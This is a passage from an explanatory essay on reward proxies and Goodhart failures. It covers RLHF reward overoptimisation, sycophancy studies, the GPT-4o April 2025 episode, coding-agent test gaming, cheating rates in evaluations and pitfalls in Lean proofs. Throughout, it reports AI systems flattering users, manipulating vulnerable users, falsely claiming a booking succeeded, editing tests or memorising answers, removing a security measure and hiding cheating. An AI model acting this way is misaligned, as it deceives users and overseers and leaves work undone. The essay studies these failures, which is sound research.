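2. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model, r, to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. By the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.
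4. Developers train the language model to write answers that get high scores. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person will ever read.

In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The trained model, π, then maximises

average reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀)

where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed:

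KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

KL divides the trained model's probability of giving each answer by the starting model's, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results over the answers the trained model gives. KL is 0 if the two models behave identically. If the trained model always gives an answer that the starting model gave 2% of the time, KL is log 50, or about 3.9.

λ is the amount of extra reward needed to offset one unit of KL. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ). When λ is large, the model hardly changes. As λ approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward, however rare it was at the start.

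Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes n answers, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the standard formula for the resulting KL divergence from the original model, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100.

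### A rare output with the highest reward

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a model can produce three outputs. The reward model's score for each output is 0.6 times its true quality plus 0.4 times a feature, such as flattery, that raters like but that doesn't improve the output.

| Output | Probability at the start | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
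| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly, and across the starting model's behaviour its scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with quality. But the rare output C has the lowest quality and the highest reward. Applying the formula for the best policy with smaller and smaller penalties gives these results:

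| λ | KL | Probability of C | Average reward | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No optimisation | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality improves at first because the model gives A more often and B less often. Once B is almost gone, the only way to gain more reward is to replace A with C, which raises the reward by 0.02 and lowers quality by 0.5. Below a λ of about 0.008, the model is worse than when it started, although its average reward has gone up in every row.

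Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. The average quality of the selected answer falls from 0.84 when n is 4 to 0.47 when n is 100, because C seldom appears among four answers but usually appears among 100.

### How true reward rises and falls

Plotting this curve for a real model would take far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, and checked the results with the gold model.

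The gold score rose and then fell as the optimisation continued, a pattern they called *overoptimisation*. With d as the square root of KL and the gold score set to 0 at the start, these formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that d, where the KL is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

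Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

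Independent, normally distributed noise would have slowed the rise in the gold score but not reversed it. So the reward models must have made other kinds of errors, such as scoring some features too highly in unusual answers.

The experiment used models that are now very old, but later work has found the same rise and decline in quality elsewhere. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The decline remained after correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers. In his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes training runs that look healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while the model's scores on other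 tests peak and then decline.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model, in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

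σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A KL limit of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they cannot identify a good answer outside that group. Developers should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M, because a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

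Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and values of M from 600 to 300,000. A curve based on √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fit about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. If gains are proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

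These experiments measure only part of the proxy gap. They treat the gold model's judgements as the truth, so they count as error only the reward model's differences from the gold model. In practice the judges are people, whose approval is itself a proxy for how much an answer helped. Training on more comparisons makes a reward model better at predicting approval, including approval that an answer did not deserve.

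### What raters cannot see

A rater sees an answer but not its consequences. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to a friend after a quarrel can judge at once whether the reply is kind, clear and confident. But the quality of the advice may depend on what the friend does a week after the rating. Training on such ratings can therefore raise approval by improving how answers look, even if the advice gets no better.

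Agreeing with people is one of the easiest ways to make an answer appeal to them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing their mistakes or giving unearned praise. This is a causal Goodhart failure, because flattery can win approval without helping anyone.

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford compared how often people and eleven AI models approved of what someone had done when that person described it and asked for advice. People approved 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also gave the models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum in which most commenters had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Lee (2026) summarises the study in Korean in *AI 아첨이란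 무엇인가*.

The next part of the study was a set of experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. On one exploratory measure, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% when the AI was not sycophantic. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again. A developer who looked only at their ratings would have concluded that the sycophantic AI was the better adviser.

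Which chatbot people rate higher can depend on what they are asked to rate. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot affirmed their views enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to have another, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The third, a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings, had about the same effects as the affirming one. People's sense of having learned something is also self-reported, but it seems closer to helpfulness than enjoyment is.

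### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

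OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the clicks may not be the only cause.

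Most of the tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, though OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The company gave more weight to the evaluations and user results than to the testers' impressions, and released the model.

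User trials were a poor check because they also measured approval, and a model that had learned to win thumbs-up clicks would be expected to do well in a trial that counted them. The experts' impressions were vaguer, but the experts were judging the model against the company's guidelines. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release, and to block a launch because of such impressions even when user trials look good.

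### Training on users' clicks

Some months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when clicks are the main training signal. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give feedback. They trained it in repeated rounds, each using feedback on the latest version, until user satisfaction stopped rising.

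The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with political views, however extreme. In another setting, its attempt to book a ticket failed with an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Raters who cannot see what a system has done will reward a false report of success.

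Real users probably would not all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users *gameable*, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave appropriate advice to the other 98%. This strategy maximises approval because each group gets the answers it rewards.

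Such targeting is hard to detect from averages. The models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training. When 2% of users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings is unrealistic because users who take harmful advice always have a good experience. But the 2% result makes this less of a problem, since the argument holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful with the same training.

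### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that taught models an unwanted habit with a less obvious connection to approval than sycophancy has. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors.

The increase came mostly from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained with a reward for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as in other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words.

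The habit spread beyond the personality the reward was meant for. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. It suspects a loop in which the reward made creatures more common in a model's answers and developers then trained models on some of those answers.

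OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before these changes and developed the same habit, so OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding product, to avoid the subject.

The harm was trivial, which makes the case easier to study than sycophancy, because no one disputes that goblins don't belong in an answer about tax law. The case also shows that even a small error in a reward can change a model's behaviour. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the present name of Yudkowsky's institute), Rogero (2026) describes the episode as a feedback loop amplifying a high-scoring behaviour.

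### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Sycophancy remained common in late 2026. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products that September. All of them gave users more considerations in favour of their position than against it, and all tended on average to agree with people and flatter them. The study found no trend over time towards more sycophancy and no significant trend on its other measures. Some of the imbalance may be reasonable, since people often have good reasons for what they think, but this is unlikely to explain the flattery.

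The test used only each model's first response, whereas people often argue with a chatbot or ask again. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) had a simulated user pressure eight widely used models over five messages. The models failed on sycophancy in 26.2% to 64.4% of conversations. The researchers deliberately chose difficult scenarios. They wrote two versions of each and, where another model had failed only one, kept that one. The rates therefore don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

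*FIGS* also measures whether a model acknowledges what the user is going through. Suppose a user believes the earth is flat and says friends have just humiliated him for it. A good answer tells him the earth is round and also responds to the humiliation. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell but the answers became colder. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen only the improvement, so a test for one proxy failure can become a proxy that leaves out part of what the developer wants.

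### Attempts to improve the measure

Developers can hire better raters and give them more time to check each answer. This removes some errors, but training then favours answers that convince the better raters. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. Paid raters do have an advantage over users because the model usually has no information about them, so it cannot adapt its flattery to each one.

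AI judges are cheaper than human judges and can compare far more answers. But Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then reflects the judge's blind spots and its preferences about language, and the model in training can learn to produce answers that the judge rates highly.

An *ensemble* uses several reward models instead of one. A cautious version gives each answer the lowest score it receives from any model. In Gans's example, a second reward model that gave output C a low score would stop it from winning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that the method helps, and a study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that it reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. An ensemble works when the models make different mistakes, but if they all learn from raters who enjoy flattery, they will probably all overrate it.

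Gans recommends leaving the language model broadly capable where possible and applying preferences later, by choosing among its outputs. Developers can then change the criteria without retraining the model. This helps when goals change, but it doesn't fix a bad reward model, as the best-of-100 result shows. If developers must train on preferences, he suggests a larger λ, which limits the damage. The protection from a KL limit also depends on how common very large reward errors are.

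Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. One version checked the conversations against a list of principles. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it made the models look safer on standard tests.

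Instructions given to a model after training can also help. Lee reports a simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which telling a chatbot not to simply agree reduced replies that supported users' delusions by 73.8%. But even carefully filtered data can produce sycophancy, and Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that no one has yet established a way to prevent it during training.

In its first response to the 2025 episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term reactions and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret following bad advice, but it also gives a model more opportunity to influence what users will later think of it. Williams and colleagues trained models over up to ten steps of conversation and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, and they expect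 manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve.

A company that measures long-term satisfaction by counting how many users come back could reward the same behaviour as one that counts thumbs-up clicks, because people in the Stanford experiments wanted to use the sycophantic AI again. Asking users a month later whether they had made up with their friend would measure the advice better, though many would not reply and some would blame the friend.

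## Working software measured by passing tests

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, can produce more code than their users have time to read, so users judge the result mostly by automated tests. These tests run the software on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. The intended value is software that does what the user asked for, and the proxy is the share of tests it passes. The agent can often run the tests itself and keep changing its code until they pass.

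Any set of tests covers only a small part of what a program may have to do, though tests seem a safer proxy than approval because flattery can't affect their results.

### Visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a 1,500-line parser for a common data format to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. For each task, the agent received a written specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking a single feature. The researchers held back an average of 93 more tests per task, which combined the same features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests checked that the program could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test required all three in one query.

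The held-out tests added no new requirements. The specification said that users would combine the features, and a reference program for each task passed every test in both sets. The second set is therefore a *held-out measure*, another measure of the same value that the optimiser has no access to. The difference between the two pass rates is an estimate of the proxy gap.

An outer program prompted each agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to develop further. Every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests but much lower on the held-out tests. For Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three methods of choosing versions.

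The worst gaps were in the largest programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28). Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues explain the trend by the number of possible interactions between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. Thinner testing probably contributed too, since the longest tasks had reference programs nine times as long as the shortest ones but almost the same number of visible tests (54 on average, compared with 53).

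The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's agent Codex produced a 2,900-line program that stored the visible test inputs with the correct output for each and could not compile anything else.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler that memorised the tests | 97% | 0% | 97 |
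| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with each feature written separately | 100% | 35% | 65 |

The genuine compiler came first, but the search method then replaced it with the memorising program, which had a higher visible score. This was a clear proxy failure, because the visible score rose by 44 points while the held-out score fell from 43% to zero.

### Gaming or lack of skill

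Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, reasoning that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But an agent can fall short of a specification without gaming the tests. The held-out tests are harder, and a beginner doing her best might also pass the simple tests and fail many of the combined ones.

Several of the study's results suggest that lack of skill explains much of the gap. Weaker models had larger gaps. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly the share of held-out tests that a program fails, and weaker programmers fail more hard tests. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Much more often, an agent had written each feature separately. In the database, for instance, the code for grouping rows could not find a column that the code for joining tables had added. The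 researchers accept that this was not deliberate.

They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. If the agents could have built a coherent program but had no incentive to, this should have closed the gap. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement is about three tests. In the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, probably because the agents couldn't do the work.

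A gap can also appear under continuous human supervision. Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler this way, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passes all of them. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so rejecting invalid ones was an unmentioned feature, like beauty in Neth's example. Half of SpecBench's held-out tests for compilers come from the same suite, so the 14.5-point gap is probably an underestimate.

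More optimisation did not reliably help. In SpecBench, the typical gap persisted as the search continued, and the worst gaps often grew. In an earlier study, included as an appendix, the same team had agents speed up small routines that run on graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of the routine on its own, and the held-out measure was the speed of training a whole model with it. In 73.8% of cases, the agent made the routine faster without making training faster. The difference between the two success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100. Some of these cases were probably real improvements too small to affect a full training run, so "reward hacking" is again too broad a label. But most of the additional proxy gains were of no use for training a model.

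The reason a database fails makes little difference to someone who needs it to work, but it matters more for predicting what better models will do. They should make fewer honest mistakes, though they may also be better at finding ways to pass a test without doing the task.

### Tests that contradict the task

ImpossibleBench (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) separates gaming from lack of skill more cleanly. It uses coding tasks from existing benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the task descriptions. A program that follows the description must fail, so an agent can pass only by departing from the description. An incompetent agent would also fail, and a good one would report the contradiction.

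Many agents instead edited the tests or wrote code that returned the demanded answer in that one case. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. In SpecBench, by contrast, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two results are compatible because a stronger model can be better both at building real software and at getting past an impossible test.

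More recently, *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gave a headline figure of 81% for how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on the benchmark SWE-bench, presumably on tasks altered in this way. The paper does not explain how this was measured. It also describes an agent that satisfied an altered test by removing a security measure it had been told to preserve. The agent then correctly reported that all the tests passed.

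These rates need careful interpretation, because an agent that follows the tests instead of the description is not always being dishonest. In real projects the description may be vague or out of date, and programmers often treat the tests as the more precise statement of what people want. Editing a test, or failing to mention that it contradicts the description, is harder to excuse than following the test.

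### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and grades its repair with tests the agent never sees. Most of those tests come from the change that originally fixed the bug. Programmers wrote them to confirm that particular repair, so the tests can reject other repairs that work.

One bug report, for example, described a date form that crashed when someone entered a very large year. The test requires the repaired form to return exactly "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions. An agent fails if it stops the crash but returns the date as the user typed it, even though the form already does this for other invalid dates. The proxy gap is negative here because the work is better than its score.

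*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) summarises two audits by OpenAI. The first covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had already screened. Of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct work. The second audit covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of them were broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes.

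Such audits need expensive experts, so Aggarwal and Hu had two AI models read each bug report and its tests, and flagged a task only when both models judged the tests too strict. On tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The 30 best entries on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

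That difference alone does not show that the failed repairs were correct, since flagged tasks might be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen only the test requirements that the bug report left open. When they regraded 2,186 failed repairs, 61% passed. Because loosening any test lets more repairs pass, they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed repairs then passed. When the model could decline to change a test and did not see the judges' comments, 49% of failed repairs passed on flagged tasks and none passed on the rest.

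If all the regraded repairs were correct, each of the 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of them would change rank. These are upper limits, because some repairs may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. SWE-bench's tests also accept some incorrect repairs. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project whose stronger tests for Verified rejected about 20% of the top entries' repairs that the original tests had accepted.

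Strict tests do more damage in training than in rankings. An agent that solves the date problem sensibly gets no reward, while one that guesses "0-0-0", or remembers it from its training data, gets full reward. Over many such tasks, training could teach agents to look for whatever passes the test, even when the task description specifies something else, which ImpossibleBench counts as cheating.

### Rates of cheating in late 2026

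In cybersecurity evaluations run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI's July 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found that every model examined sometimes broke these rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

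AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability and suspects that training methods matter more. AISI counts attempts to cheat, while ImpossibleBench counts an agent as cheating only if it passes an impossible test, which takes skill. This may explain why only ImpossibleBench found a trend. Asking the models afterwards was of limited use because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

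The newest models from some developers appear to cheat much less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Results for some of the 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios, were as follows:

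| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes directly from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and those for Grok and the two Claude models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The differences between the models support AISI's view that training matters more than capability. They do not show how much cheating has fallen, because Gray Swan's scenarios differ from AISI's and cover much more than software tests. A model that rarely cheats could still have a large gap on SpecBench, where most failures were not deliberate.

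Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play a strong chess program. The instructions said that the test was of "your ability to play chess", but a chess engine was available on the same computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra played five new games without using the engine and lost them all. When the instructions replaced "ability" with "own reasoning" but didn't define it, Astra used the engine in one game out of ten.

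The samples are small, and Hoang chose the shorter wording after trying 41 variants, but a drop from 20 of 20 games to none of five is too large to be chance. It suggests that Astra had not been knowingly breaking a rule, since it followed the rule once someone stated it. A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that this is not very reassuring, because users need to know before they ask that the model will do what they intend, and cannot try dozens of wordings to find one that works.

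Long's objection seems right for anyone who relies on the result. NIST takes a similar position on evaluations, judging whether the model's solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. But Hoang's result shows that a clearer description can sometimes fix the problem with little effort.

Besides dishonesty and misunderstanding, a general habit of producing something that looks like success may explain why models cheat. *Why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on agent tasks also tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions more often, such as how to use a software tool that does not exist. This habit could explain both behaviors, but so could another cause, such as the developer's priorities.

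### Held-out tests and independent specifications

The simplest fix is to withhold some tests, as SpecBench does. This reveals a gap that the visible score does not show, but only while nobody optimises against the withheld tests. If a developer repeatedly picks the version that does best on them, or tells the agent which ones it failed, those tests become part of the objective and the developer needs new ones.

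Asking an agent to check itself has had mixed results. In the study of graphics-chip routines, the researchers had the model review its history for signs of gaming whenever its score improved. This cut the share of proxy gains that came with no real gain from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second benchmark, which included scheduling and packing problems, the same procedure raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

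Biyani and Dvijotham's SpecGuard looks for contradictory tests before an agent starts work. It has four steps:

1. A model reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification, a short program that computes the intended behaviour.
2. A second copy of the model translates the tests into the same formal language.
3. A third copy matches each translated test to the specification, or reports that it cannot.
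4. Where possible, a proof checker confirms that no program could satisfy both.

One task's description required four-digit years, such as 0001 for the year 1, but an altered test accepted only 001. The specification produces 0001, so the system detects the conflict without any agent attempting the task.

On 349 altered SWE-bench tasks, SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of conflicts (with Claude Fable 5) and proved up to 51.1% (with GPT-5.6 Sol). With Sol, it wrongly cleared 8.1% of the altered tasks, while a majority vote of five direct judgements by the same model wrongly cleared 39.8%. This comparison somewhat favors SpecGuard, because it returned no verdict on 34.9% of the altered tasks, while the direct judgements always gave one. The direct judgements caught slightly more conflicts (60.2% against 57.0%) and raised fewer false alarms on sound tasks (2.3% against 6.0%). A developer who treated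 all of SpecGuard's undecided tasks as suspect would catch about 92% of conflicts but would also hold back about 24% of sound tasks.

The system did less well on 22 real conflicts from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found nine (eight with proofs), wrongly cleared one, and left twelve undecided.

Hiding the tests from the model that writes the specification prevents it from copying their errors. In *SpecGuardBench*, a separate project despite the name, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how readily models copy what they are given. They gave four coding agents a specification and a reference program, and asked them to write checks that would reject a faulty program and accept every correct one. No agent succeeded on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Their checks often required details of the reference program that the specification left open, the same fault that Aggarwal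 and Hu found in tests written by people. When the reference program was itself faulty, the success rate fell by 19 to 31 points.

SpecGuard's proofs also depend on the translations. A manual audit of 60 proofs found that 52 used faithful translations of the description and the test. One of the other eight never used the test's requirements, so the checker would have accepted it regardless of what they were.

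## Correctness measured by machine-checked proof

Tests check a program on a limited number of inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. A *proof checker* is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Here the intended value is the correctness of a theorem or a piece of software, and the proxy is a proof that the checker accepts. This proxy seems much safer than human approval, because the checker rejects any argument with a gap, however persuasive. But an accepted proof establishes only the formal statement as written, which may not match what anyone meant.

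### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A Lean file contains statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Lean's users share a library, Mathlib, which has more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

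The kernel can have bugs, and the number discovered rose sharply in 2026 as AI models became good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that some people feared an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has never seen an agent try this unless asked to. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. This does not catch an error in the theorem statement, because every checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

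### Statements that are true for the wrong reason

Take the claim that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In ordinary mathematics this is false. If x is not 0, then x times 1/x is 1, so 1/x cannot be 0, and 1/0 has no value at all. In Lean, however, division has to return a value for every pair of numbers, so Mathlib defines anything divided by 0 as 0. This line is therefore a complete and valid proof:

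```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The part before ":=" states that there is a real number x with 1/x = 0. The part after it gives x = 0 and leaves the arithmetic to Lean. If the statement also required x ≠ 0, nobody could prove it.

Subtraction has a similar convention. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, so 8 − 64 equals 0. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program never crashes on inputs shorter than 64 − 8 bytes, but types 8 − 64. The statement now covers only inputs shorter than 0 bytes, which don't exist, so it is true of every program, including one that always crashes. Logicians call a statement *vacuous* when it holds only because nothing meets its conditions.

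A statement can also lose its intended meaning without any odd convention. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function f on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1) attains its maximum. A faithful version requires one point x in the set where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y. If the translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement requires only that for every y there is some x with f(x) at least as large as f(y). Choosing x = y proves this immediately, whether or not f has a maximum.

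Some errors instead make the statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly safe because no proof of the statement will ever pass.

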